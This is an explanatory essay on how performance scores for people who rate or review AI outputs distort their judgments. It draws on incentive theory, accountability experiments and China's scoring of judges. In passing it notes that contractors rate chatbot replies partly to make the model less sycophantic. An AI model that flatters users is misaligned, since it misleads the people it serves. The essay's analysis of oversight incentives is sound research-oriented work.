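# How scoring human overseers distorts their judgment of AI outputs

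## Who scores the people who judge AI outputs, and on what?

Companies that build AI systems, and organisations that use them, pay people called overseers to judge what the systems produce. Some are raters, who compare or grade outputs so that a developer can train or evaluate a model. Others are reviewers, who accept, correct or reject an output before anyone acts on it. Employers often score both groups on how fast they work, how often their answers are right, how often their answers match someone else's, and how often someone overrules them. These scores can change the judgments they measure. Courts have the longest record of this, because governments and court administrators have scored judges in similar ways for decades. Scholars have studied the effects mainly in China and the United States.

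### Rating and reviewing

A rater might, for example, compare two cover letters that a model wrote for a user who pasted in a job advertisement. The rater checks whether each letter covers the required experience, is grammatical and has a suitable tone for an employer, then picks one. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelancer who does a very similar task on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. She reads real, anonymised chats, mostly in 30-minute blocks, and grades the model's answers against a rubric.

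The leading AI companies still rely on this work. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic. A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, citing an internal document. Anthropic's September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection and safety evaluation among the jobs the company gives to workers on data platforms.

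Some reviewers decide individual cases. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing a claim for a knee operation. An examiner opens the file with the recommendation already on the screen and can accept it, change it (by paying for part of the treatment, say) or reject it and pay in full. The decision affects one claimant. Other reviewers correct text. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, describes this work in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Kirk's team has to fix every error that an AI tool introduces before the client sees the content. When the client complains about an error, the team has to search the version history to show that the tool made it.

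### From ratings to a reward model

A rater's choice becomes training data and has no effect on the user whose chat it concerns. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the simplest procedure in four steps. First, raters rank several outputs. Second, if more than one person ranked the same output, the developer combines the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Fourth, the developer uses the reward model's scores to train the chatbot, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods train the chatbot on the rankings directly, and others use an AI model in place of the rater.

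The third step usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the standard choice. The reward model assigns each answer a number, r, and the formula converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is about 73%, and by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains a reward model this way and calls its score a proxy for quality. In this basic form, every recorded choice carries the same weight, whether the rater thought for five minutes or guessed. Anything that shifts many raters' choices in one direction therefore shifts the reward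 model the same way.

### Four kinds of score

Several parties may do the scoring. The AI developer decides whether to accept a batch of data, and the vendor scores the workers it supplies. On the OpenAI projects that Cox described, one group of contractors checks the work of another. Scale AI has automated much of this checking. Its *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that compare each annotation with the project's quality rules, while human experts handle the edge cases. The company also checks each contributor's activity on the platform for signs of low effort. Its customers score it in turn, and it advertises that they accept 97% of its data on the first pass. Workers often have only a vague idea of the rules they are scored by. Of those whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 14% said that their employer had made the metrics completely clear.

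An output target is a required number of items per period, or a maximum time per item. It costs almost nothing to run because the platform already records the timing data. An employer can see how long an item stayed open, but not what the rater did in that time or whether a hard item deserved longer.

Working unusually fast or slowly can also count as a warning sign, even when raters have no time target. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI feedback on fiction, the researchers checked each annotator's median time per story, the spread of those times and the rate of agreement with others after every batch. They then graded the outliers' work by hand and had other annotators redo about 360 responses. The contractors who check other contractors' work for OpenAI treat very fast completion as a possible sign that a rater has handed the task to an AI model.

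Accuracy scores compare the overseer's answer with one that the employer trusts. Employers usually do this with gold questions, which are test items with answers fixed in advance, mixed into ordinary work. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an engineering post from the medical AI company Qure.ai, describes one such system. The company puts a fixed copy of a trusted annotation into a batch, the annotator answers without seeing it, and software scores how closely the two match. The pass mark is 85% for transcription and 90% for translation. The comparison takes some care, since two correct translations of a question about malaria can share almost no words. Employers can also check accuracy with an audit, in which a second person re-examines a sample of finished work.

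Gold questions catch random clicking well, but they can only test items for which somebody has already settled the answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preferences often have no true answer. A rater who misses a gold question may have been careless, or may disagree with whoever wrote it. Coyne argues that testing raters against the designers' answers makes sense only if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment to new cases. OpenAI took that view of the job in 2022, when it trained the chatbot forerunner InstructGPT. It used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off in choosing raters.

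An agreement score measures how often a rater's answer matches that of other raters, an auditor or a machine. It needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for questions that gold items handle badly. The raw percentage can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of answers as acceptable. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the most agreement possible beyond chance. If the two raters agree on 91% of items, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

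Real figures are often in that range. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed the grades that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles, most of them machine-written, on a scale of one to seven. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same grade 68.5% of the time, and their weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more than small ones, was 0.50. On coherence, the weighted kappa was 0.31. Some of the disagreement came from the raters' habits. Certain raters graded consistently harder than others, and one used the middle of the scale unusually. A harsh rater can rank the summaries in the same order as a lenient one and still give few of the same grades.

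An agreement score doesn't show who was right, or whether two people who agree share a mistake. A group's agreement rate may also differ from its accuracy. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, had experts grade a subset of answers three times and counted any rating within the experts' range as accurate. The ordinary raters reached 87% on that test, but they agreed with one another 67% of the time on the full dataset. Some developers do not select raters by agreement. In a 2022 project that Coyne discusses, Anthropic's researchers removed a few people for very poor work but otherwise did not filter raters by agreement, hoping that a varied crowd would serve as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

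The override rate is the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the AI's recommendation. The reversal rate is how often a supervisor or auditor changes the reviewer's own decision. Both are easy to compute from a log, but they don't measure whether the changes were correct. If a system makes five mistakes in a hundred recommendations, a reviewer who overrides only those five has an override rate of 5%, and so does a reviewer who rejects five good recommendations and accepts every mistake. Errors that a reviewer accepts and nobody reopens don't show up in either rate.

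The person who overrules a worker may also know less about the subject than the worker does. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone without that expertise had marked down one of their answers. The worker said managers often preferred that people raise their average with more good work instead of appealing.

### Why employers keep score

Most employers never meet their raters. The respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey worked for 28 different vendors, many of them from home, and one of those vendors, GlobalLogic, hires partly through at least seven subcontractors. Paying by the task can also discourage careful work, because without a check on quality, a guess earns as much as a considered answer. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India who did annotation work for Invisible Technologies, told the Reuters Institute for *Meet the journalists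 training the AI models that might replace them* that she earned more the more tasks she completed.

One rater, a contractor who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Other raters lost their jobs for having an AI model do the rating. Without scores, an employer would struggle to tell these people from conscientious raters. The problem is milder for companies that mark school and university exams. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that these companies have large pools of trained markers, many of whom stay for years. AI developers often hire for temporary projects, and a few erratic raters do more damage in a smaller pool.

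Judgments of AI outputs also often have no right answer to be scored against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed reply that one user likes and another finds too long. No later event proves either of them wrong. Without a right answer, an employer tends to fall back on what it can count: time, matches and corrections.

### Judges and overseers side by side

Court administrators have had much the same difficulty, because they need to know whether judges do their work well and that work is hard to check. The scores they chose look similar to those used for people who judge AI outputs. China went furthest, with a national set of 31 indices that it used until the end of 2014.

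| Score for an AI overseer | Nearest score for a judge | Where the two differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output target: items per hour, or minutes per item | Closure rate: the share of cases that a judge or court finishes within a period | Raters can often skip an item or pass it on; a judge usually has to decide the case |
| Accuracy on gold questions or audits | Case review: an internal check on whether a concluded case contained an error | An audit resembles case review closely, but courts do not plant test cases among real ones |
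| Agreement score | Matching the higher court: how well a judge's rulings fit what the court above holds or would hold | Raters mostly match their equals; judges match their superiors |
| Override rate, or the rate at which a supervisor changes the overseer's decision | Reversal rate: how often a higher court changes the judge's decisions | A reviewer who overrides departs from a machine's advice; a reversal comes from a person with authority over the judge |

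The jobs themselves differ in ways that the table leaves out.

- Judges generally give written reasons for their judgments, which other people can read and criticise. A rater may leave only a click or a number, though some projects also ask for a written critique.
- A party who loses in court can usually appeal. A chatbot's answer has no losing party, so nobody outside the project contests a rating. Raters who want to contest their own scores may find no procedure for it: one Outlier worker spent three months suspended, without a formal route of appeal, until a manager stepped in.
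- Many judges stay on the bench for decades. The median respondent to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had been with their employer for one year.
- Judges in many countries have some legal protection against dismissal. Vendors can drop a rater at once, and 31% of the survey's respondents had been through a suspension.
- A judge signs the ruling, and the parties know who decided. Raters are often anonymous to the developer that uses their work and to the public that uses the chatbot.
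- One ruling binds particular people, who may lose money, a home or their liberty. One rating goes into a pool with many others. Developers commonly collect between one and five ratings per item when they evaluate models, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* found that reliable results often take more than ten.

Reviewers resemble judges in some ways and raters in others. The insurance examiner's decision affects one identifiable claimant, who may be able to challenge it, and the insurer may require a written reason for departing from the software's recommendation. But the examiner has an ordinary employment contract and sees that recommendation at the start of each case.

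## Why would a score change a judgment instead of just measuring it?

A score can change an overseer's judgment once pay or future work depends on it, because the overseer then has a reason to do the job differently. It may have no effect if the overseer doesn't know about it or has no reason to care. In economists' models, a worker may shift effort towards whatever the employer measures, or may report what the boss is likely to think. Psychologists have studied how people reason when they expect to answer to someone for a judgment. These theories rest on different assumptions, so they fail under different conditions.

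### Paying for speed when nobody can see care

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a proposal by some reformers to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that the tests covered and neglect creative thinking and writing. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had even passed test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

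In the simplest case, a rater can put effort into speed (s) or care (c) and values a unit of either at v, perhaps out of pride in the work. The employer can count finished items but can't see care, so it pays a bonus of b for each unit of speed. Effort is tiring, and its cost, C, depends only on the total. The rater's payoff is:

vs + vc + bs − C(s + c)

With no bonus, a unit of effort is worth v to the rater whether it goes to care or speed. The rater works until the burden of another unit would exceed v, and doesn't mind how the effort is divided, so will willingly follow a request to be careful. If a bonus adds b for each unit spent on speed, the rater gains b by moving a unit from care to speed, while total effort and its burden stay the same. This is true of every unit, so the rater keeps moving effort until no care is left. Any positive bonus has this effect, however small.

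This result depends entirely on the assumption about cost. Suppose that speed and care tire the rater separately, so that the cost is C₁(s) + C₂(c). The rater then increases speed until the next unit costs v + b, and increases care until the next unit costs v, exactly as before the bonus. Care doesn't fall at all. One formula covers both cases and the ground between them:

C = s²/2 + c²/2 + k × s × c

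Here k is how much effort on one task adds to the strain of the other. When k is 1, only the total matters. When k is 0, the costs are separate. A negative k means that each kind of effort makes the other easier, as when a rater who has studied the rubric closely works both faster and better. With v set at 4 and b at 1, the rater chooses these amounts:

| k | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
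| 1 (only the total matters) | 4 units, divided in any way | speed 5, care 0 |
| 0.5 (partly competing) | speed 2.67, care 2.67 | speed 4, care 2 |
| 0 (separate) | speed 4, care 4 | speed 5, care 4 |
| −0.5 (each helps the other) | speed 8, care 8 | speed 9.33, care 8.67 |

Rating probably resembles the second row more than the first. There the bonus cuts care by a quarter.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out which bonus is best overall, counting the employer's gains and the worker's costs together. If the employer can measure speed exactly, the best bonus in this example is the value of a unit of speed minus k times the value of a unit of care. At k = 0.5, an employer who values care twice as much as speed should pay no bonus, and one who values care even more should discourage speed. In another example, a builder renovates a house, and the job is worthless without some quality that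 the owner can't measure. The best contract in that case is a fixed wage. This result holds only if the builder will do some work without a bonus, which is possible because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit.

The theory would be wrong about overseers if they took just as much care when pay for speed went up. It applies less where the employer also measures care, or where the output target is a minimum that the overseer already exceeds easily.

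In an appendix to *Nudges for Judges* (2021), Petkun applies the model to US federal judges, whose courts publish a list of motions that have waited more than six months for a decision. A judge can take steps that speed up a case, such as holding a pre-trial conference, or that make it fairer, such as allowing more time to gather evidence. Officials can easily see how long a motion took, but checking whether the judge was fair generally takes an appeal, which is expensive and can also reach the wrong result. In the model, a judge's chance of promotion therefore rises with speed alone.

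Petkun assumes that a little effort at fairness is no burden to the judge. Otherwise, the judge in this model would put no effort into fairness, even without the list. He also assumes that speed and fairness compete for the judge's effort, which he thinks reasonable because fair procedures often slow a case down. Under these assumptions, a stronger reward for speed reduces effort on fairness. A second version of the model treats the list as a deadline for a judge who procrastinates. A large enough penalty makes that judge finish in time, but total effort on the ruling stays the same or falls. Petkun tested the list's actual effects separately, using court records.

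### Reporting what the boss is likely to think

Speed is easy to count, but when the work is giving an opinion, an employer may have only another opinion to compare it with. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that in this situation, a firm's attempt to make workers work hard also gives them a reason to agree with their supervisor.

Suppose a manager wants a worker to study a question properly but can't watch them think. The manager forms their own answer and pays more when the worker's answer matches it. If both look at the evidence, both should usually get close to the truth, so a match suggests that the worker studied the question. But a match is weaker evidence of that when the worker can guess the manager's answer without studying the question.

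Suppose an auditor checks a rater's work, and the rater has noticed that in close cases the auditor picks the longer of two chatbot answers 80% of the time. In one such case the rater prefers the shorter answer, and that preference doesn't help predict the auditor's choice. An honest report then has a 20% chance of matching the auditor's choice, and the opposite report has an 80% chance. If a match earns one point, the honest report earns 0.6 points less on average. If the rater reports the longer answer to score better, the employer gets a prediction of the auditor's choice instead of the independent opinion it is paying for.

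A rater who knew nothing about the auditor's habits would do best to answer honestly, because the rater's own reading would be the best available guide to what another careful reader will think. The yes-man theory doesn't apply when raters can't predict the auditor's view, when facts determine the score, or when raters care more about answering honestly than about the points.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep honest reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a firm doesn't have to choose, because what they call an integrity contract can get both hard work and truthful reports from the same worker. So the problem lies in how a firm uses the comparison. There is little reason to expect an ordinary agreement score to achieve the same result.

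*Do the Right Thing* (1999) found similar behaviour in an experiment where staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who had to answer for their decisions sometimes stressed information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. That fits the yes-man theory, but it also fits the explanation that the staff came to believe what they said.

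### How people think when they expect to explain themselves

Prendergast's worker still has a private opinion and chooses whether to report it. Psychologists have found that the opinion itself can change. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on people who expect to justify their judgments to someone else. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, while those who don't know often think harder and look for objections in advance. People who have already committed to a view spend their effort defending it.

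Accountability helps only under fairly narrow conditions, which Tetlock described to the journalist Julie Beck for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017). People need to know beforehand that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said. Most forms of accountability, he said, do not improve judgment. Beck also quoted the review's warning that people who consider their audience illegitimate may insist on their views more strongly or stop trying. A rater who thinks the scoring is unfair might do either.

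Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three patterns at once in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to stay confidential. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating their positions, and half afterwards.

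People who wrote their thoughts first shifted their positions towards the views of a known audience. On a seven-point scale where higher is more liberal, they averaged 4.80 with no audience, 5.49 when they expected a liberal and 4.37 when they expected a conservative. An unknown audience raised the complexity of their written thoughts, meaning how far they recognised several sides of an issue and connected them. The researchers graded complexity out of seven, and the average was 2.05 with an unknown audience and 1.56 with none. Among people who had already stated a position, the unknown audience lowered complexity from 1.64 to 1.39.

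These differences are modest and near the bottom of the scale, and political questions like these have no answer key, so more complex thoughts weren't necessarily more accurate. To the researchers' surprise, people shifted towards their audience's view only when they had time to think, while those who stated a position straight away barely moved. Controlling for the thoughts each person had written down reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it. Many participants had apparently tried to see the issue as their future listener would, and had partly persuaded themselves.

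Thinking harder can also make a judgment worse. One task in *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) was to predict a student's grades. Some of the 160 participants were told only how many hours a week the student studied, either 3 or 31. Others were also given irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis. Such details tend to pull predictions towards the average, and the pull was stronger for people who expected to justify their answers. They used more of the information but were no better at telling which parts mattered.

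The accountable participants' thinking had changed, and they had not just become more cautious about what they wrote down. Caution alone should make all predictions less extreme, including those based only on useful facts. But accountable participants also responded more strongly to extra information that was relevant to the student's grades.

### Answering for the result or for the method

What overseers have to answer for matters, as well as who will judge them. People can be held accountable for whether a decision proved right (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviewed the laboratory studies and found that most favoured process accountability. People who answered for their method gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in something that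 was failing. One explanation is that people worry less about bad luck when they can point to a sensible method.

Patil and colleagues doubted that these findings would carry over to real workplaces. In most of the experiments, people who had to justify their method didn't know which methods the evaluator considered good, which itself encourages careful thought. But employers usually publish their procedures, and workers can follow a bad procedure as easily as a good one. The experimenters had also often offered the process group a respectful interview and the outcome group only a cash bonus, so this difference in treatment may partly explain the gap between the groups. Some laboratory results also favored outcome accountability. In one study, it hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but helped on tasks that required people to take in a whole pattern.

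The largest later test also favoured holding people accountable for outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 people and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned people to be held accountable for their accuracy, their method or both. Half of the method score came from counts, such as how often a person updated a forecast, and half from other forecasters' ratings of the person's written reasoning.

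The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities given and what happened. Zero is perfect and two is the worst score. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. The outcome group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28, the mixed group's 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. The gap between the outcome and process groups was fairly small, but it widened over the season. Process accountability had a different benefit. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group.

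Chang and colleagues point out that their forecasters had good conditions for learning from results, because every question eventually had a clear answer and they received accuracy scores about three times a month. Overseers often have no such answer to learn from. The "outcome" in a gold question or an audit is often another person's judgment, even though both look like outcome accountability. A reversal in court is also another person's judgment. If the overseer can predict that person's views, the experiments with known audiences are probably a better guide than the forecasting tournament.

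### Telling the effects apart

Together, these theories predict four changes in an overseer's work, two of which are easy to confuse. Conformity means moving one's own judgment towards what others think or what one expects them to think. Strategic agreement means reporting a judgment one doesn't hold in order to score better.

| Effect | What changes | Which way the answers move | What should undo it |
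| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less care | How closely the overseer looks | More errors, above all on hard items | Ending the pay for speed, or measuring care too |
| Conformity | What the overseer believes | Towards the expected view | Keeping other people's views hidden from the start |
| Strategic agreement | What the overseer reports | Towards the expected view | Ending the reward for matching |
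| Defensive decisions | How much weight the overseer gives to blame | Towards the option that is harder to punish | Changing which errors bring a penalty |

Removing the audience separates conformity from strategic agreement. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move toward their audience's view and return to their own once the audience is gone. An employer could ask raters to judge some items anonymously and without a score. Raters whose answers return to what they were before scoring began had been agreeing strategically, while those whose answers stay as they were under scoring have probably changed their minds. The items should be new, because people defend positions they have already taken. A rater who reported a false preference and had to write a paragraph supporting it may believe it a month later.

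Less care is harder to recognise than the table suggests. A hurried rater may use a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, and if the auditor also likes long answers, this will look like agreement. One check is to give the rater more time but keep the reward for matching. A rater who was only hurrying should improve, while one who was agreeing strategically has no reason to change.

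Defensive decisions depend on the penalties, not on anyone's opinion of the case. If a rater loses points for missing a dangerous output but not for flagging a harmless one, the rater will flag anything doubtful, including outputs that both the rater and the auditor would guess are harmless. If the employer reversed the penalties, the same rater would start letting doubtful outputs through. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a form of defensiveness that looks like conformity from outside. Forecasters who fear blame may stay close to the consensus, reasoning that "they can't fire all of us". They may privately expect something else, and a prize for being right when the crowd is wrong could get them to say so.

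A score can also work as intended, but the employer may not be able to tell from its own figures whether it has. Suppose that two raters each choose the better of two answers 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If both become more careful and reach 90% accuracy, their agreement will rise to 82%. But it would rise to 100% if both picked the longer answer every time. To find out which has happened, the employer needs to measure accuracy without counting it towards anyone's score, using items that the raters can't tell apart from the rest.

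## What happened when China scored its judges by numbers?

China's Supreme People's Court used one set of statistics, the Case Quality Assessment System (CQAS), to score the country's courts and judges. It ran a pilot in 2008, adopted the full system nationally in 2011 and abandoned it in the last days of 2014. The national score had risen almost every year.

The Supreme People's Court oversaw about 120,000 judges in more than 3,000 courts and couldn't tell from Beijing which judges worked carefully. Local legislatures chose the court presidents and local governments paid most of the courts' bills, so presidents had local officials to please when they reported on their judges. The Supreme People's Court hoped that numbers would let it assess judges despite these local loyalties.

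### Thirty-one indices

The designers put 11 indices under fairness and ten each under efficiency and impact, according to China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019). The scores for the three groups were combined into one. The table shows some of the main indices. The national weights come from Chan's *An Uphill Battle* (2016), an article on Chinese civil courts, and Fan's *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (2024), a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges.

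| Group | Share of the overall score | Some of its indices, with their share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 40% | Final judgments later corrected (21%); first-instance judgments corrected on appeal (19%); trials with a lay assessor (7%) |
| Efficiency | 30% | Cases closed within the legal time limit (15%); cases closed per judge per year (11%) |
| Impact | 30% | Judgments fully enforced (15%); applications to reopen a case (10%); cases settled by mediation (8%); cases withdrawn (6%) |

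A judgment counted as corrected if a higher court changed it or sent it back for a new trial. The weights of 19% and 21% were shares of the fairness group, not of the whole score. Together they made up 16% of the total, more than any other pair.

Under these definitions, a court's fairness score depended largely on how often higher courts let its judgments stand. A court earned credit for impact when parties settled or dropped a case, outcomes in which the judge made no ruling. One fairness index covered the quality of written judgments, but many courts paid it little attention. The high court of Shaanxi province drafted grading rules for that index in 2010, and the most concrete of them deducted points for more than six misspellings or for omitting the court's full name.

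### A race against other courts

The Supreme People's Court compared a court's figures with the highest, lowest and average figures in the country rather than with a pass mark, so a court could improve and still fall behind. Some provincial high courts published league tables of the courts below them, although the Supreme People's Court never officially endorsed this. These high courts also picked a few indices as "hard targets" that lower courts had to meet. In 2013 Shanghai's high court announced that it had ranked first in the country for fairness for five years. Jiangsu's high court claimed to lead on the overall score. Shaanxi's high court, which had done less well, reported that more of its indices were in a good position than before.

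Each judge had a score as well. Judges' scores added up to a score for their division, and the divisions' scores added up to the court's. In some cities, court leaders used the scores to set judges' year-end bonuses, which could be as large as their base salaries. A judge who did much worse than colleagues on an important index could lose the bonus or be fined. In serious cases, the court transferred or demoted the judge. A low ranking for the court also hurt its president's chances of promotion.

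In fieldwork published in 2015, Jonathan Kinkel and William Hurst found that ordinary judges in China could lose points when a higher court sent their cases back. They reported that a local court in Shenzhen had instructions to keep the share of cases reversed or sent back on appeal to 12% or less.

### One court's year

The most detailed evidence comes from a busy court in one of China's richest coastal cities, which researchers named Court J. They obtained the newsletters that its leaders circulated to judges in 2012. Most local courts sent out a newsletter monthly, but Court J's came out at least weekly. The court's poor ranking was a constant theme.

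In the 15 months to the end of 2011, the higher court reversed 73 of Court J's judgments and sent back another 29. These 102 cases were 0.65% of Court J's total, and it ranked last in its city. That rate was apparently far below the Shenzhen limit, but the two figures may not be comparable, because a percentage of all cases decided is much lower than a percentage of those appealed.

Court J's leaders ordered a case review of every corrected judgment. There were 16 in the first quarter of 2012, and the court's own committee found eight of the original decisions satisfactory. It called six "basically satisfactory", which seems to have meant that the judge could have done better but made no serious mistake, given the workload. It found the other two unsatisfactory. In a hit-and-run case, the leaders wrote that the higher court had ordered a retrial to keep itself out of trouble after the defendant's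 sister sent letters to everyone.

The committee's verdicts show that senior judges saw reversals as a poor measure of fairness even while they pressed their staff to avoid them. The verdicts don't prove that the higher court was wrong, because the committee had an obvious interest in clearing its own judges. The higher court was also competing, because one of its own indices rose when it corrected final judgments from lower courts. It could improve that index only by making a lower court look worse.

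The other index that worried Court J was the share of cases closed within the legal time limit, normally six months. Its leaders examined 200 cases that had run over, all of which counted equally against the court. In about 47%, the judge had a legitimate reason, such as waiting for forensic evidence, and had followed the procedure for an extension. In another 47%, the judge had given a reason but skipped some of the procedure. The excuse was bad in only about 6%.

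In late March 2012, Court J's leaders began a drive to clear 387 overdue cases by the end of May. Judges had to report progress every week and name a closing date for each new case, and the court held them to those dates. The newsletter printed tables of unresolved cases, naming the judge responsible for each, twelve times in the first half of the year. Ten days before the deadline, judges had closed 342 cases, seven short of the 90% target. By 31 May they had closed 367, or 94.8%. Several of the remaining 20 involved Taiwanese or Korean defendants, and in some the court couldn't find the defendant and had to publish a notice.

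The newsletters don't record how judges closed the last 25 cases in ten days, or whether those decisions were worse than usual. In fieldwork elsewhere, the researchers had seen judges repeatedly visit stubborn litigants at home, call in favours from other government offices and offer extra compensation from court funds. Some of these litigants may have benefited from these efforts.

Court J is an extreme case, which is partly why the researchers chose it. Judges at a court in the middle of its league table might have felt much less pressure. The newsletters also present the leaders' side, and a leader's instruction doesn't prove that judges followed it. The researchers later interviewed about ten judges from different parts of the country, too few to show how common any practice was. The Supreme People's Court publicly condemned some of the same habits, which is better evidence that Court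 J was not alone.

### Better scores without better judging

The oldest way for courts to protect their scores was to refuse cases. Before the CQAS, the usual measure of speed was the clearance rate, the number of cases closed as a percentage of those accepted. Suppose a court accepts 1,000 cases in a year and closes 900, a rate of 90%. If it accepts 50 more in December and can't finish them by New Year, the rate falls to 85.7%. If it refuses them, the rate stays at 90%. In many parts of China it was hard to file a case after October. This hurt would-be litigants, who didn't appear in the statistics. For someone rating AI outputs, the nearest equivalent would be to skip items that look likely to lower their score.

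The Supreme People's Court knew about this and designed the time-limit index partly to stop it. Under the index, a case filed in December and still open at New Year did not count as late, so a court no longer had a reason to refuse it. But many local courts went on using their own closing rate alongside the official indices, China Justice Observer notes, and the refusals continued.

The new index instead gave judges a reason to leave time out of the six-month count. The law allowed this for certain periods, such as the two months a plaintiff in an injury case might need to get a medical report. Judges also left out time when they had no such grounds, sometimes to put off a ruling that they expected the parties to appeal. Fan describes courts that asked parties to sign a consent to mediation when they filed, so that the court could deduct time later if it needed to.

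A third method was to relabel settlements. When two parties settled privately, the plaintiff usually withdrew the case, and the court recorded a withdrawal. In Court J's province, mediation had a weight of 12% and withdrawal only 5%. A senior official at Court J therefore told judges to try their best to get such parties to close the case as a court mediation. If ten cases in every hundred were relabeled, the mediation rate would rise by ten percentage points and the withdrawal rate would fall by ten. The court's score would gain 1.2 points from the first change and lose 0.5 from the second, a net gain of 0.7 with no additional settlements.

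The last method used the difference between two dockets. Chinese courts handle simple cases under a simplified procedure with one judge, and harder ones under a standard procedure with a panel. Mediated cases on the standard docket counted for more in the mediation rate. Some courts started most cases on the simplified docket and moved one across only when it was about to settle. Suppose a court has ten cases and four will settle. If all ten go on the standard docket, its mediation rate there is 40%. If the court moves only the four that will settle, the rate is 100%. The other six stay on the simplified docket, where a failed mediation hurts the court's score less. This reverses the purpose of the two procedures, since a case about to settle hardly needs a panel of judges.

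### Why judges preferred a settlement

Relabelling changed only the records, but Chan argues that the scores also changed what happened to litigants, because they made a settlement safer for the judge than a ruling. Parties can't appeal a mediated settlement, and it is less likely than a judgment to be reopened later. It also closes the case, often faster than a trial would. A judge who persuaded the parties to settle could therefore improve their scores for corrections, time limits and mediation at once.

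This weakens a hope raised by Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that an employer can protect care by measuring it alongside speed. The CQAS measured both in a way, but its measure of care covered only judgments that somebody could correct, and a judge could score better on it by giving fewer judgments.

Chinese law requires both parties to agree to mediation freely. China Justice Observer reports that some judges eagerly urged parties to settle and, in rare cases, used pressure or inducements. Chan describes a similar effect after judgment. For example, a court awards a plaintiff two million yuan, but the defendant doesn't pay. The enforcement judge encourages the plaintiff to accept one million because the judge needs to close the file. Debtors who understand this can delay payment on purpose.

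Chan supports the argument with the scoring rules and anonymous interviews with judges, one of whom described working "factory style" when there were too many cases. But mediation was also national policy under Wang Shengjun, who led the Supreme People's Court from 2008 to 2013 and saw it as a way to keep society stable. Judges would have heard that message even if nobody had counted their settlements. The scores probably strengthened the policy, but Chan doesn't measure how many settlements would have gone to judgment without the scores.

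### What the scores did well

The scores gave the Supreme People's Court information that it couldn't easily have got otherwise. Without them, a judge's reputation with the court president counted for more, and the president might owe favours locally. The scores didn't depend on personal connections. Central authorities could also use them to check the presidents, who were responsible for checking the other judges.

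Some judges really were idle. Court J's leaders found cases in which the judge had paused the time limit for an arbitrary reason, or had several times cited mediation that the file didn't record. Without an enforced time limit, the parties in these cases would have kept waiting. Some cases in the newsletter's tables had been open for more than 18 months. China Justice Observer concluded that appraisal had largely achieved the Supreme People's Court's goals, though some judges had undermined them by pursuing the indices to extremes.

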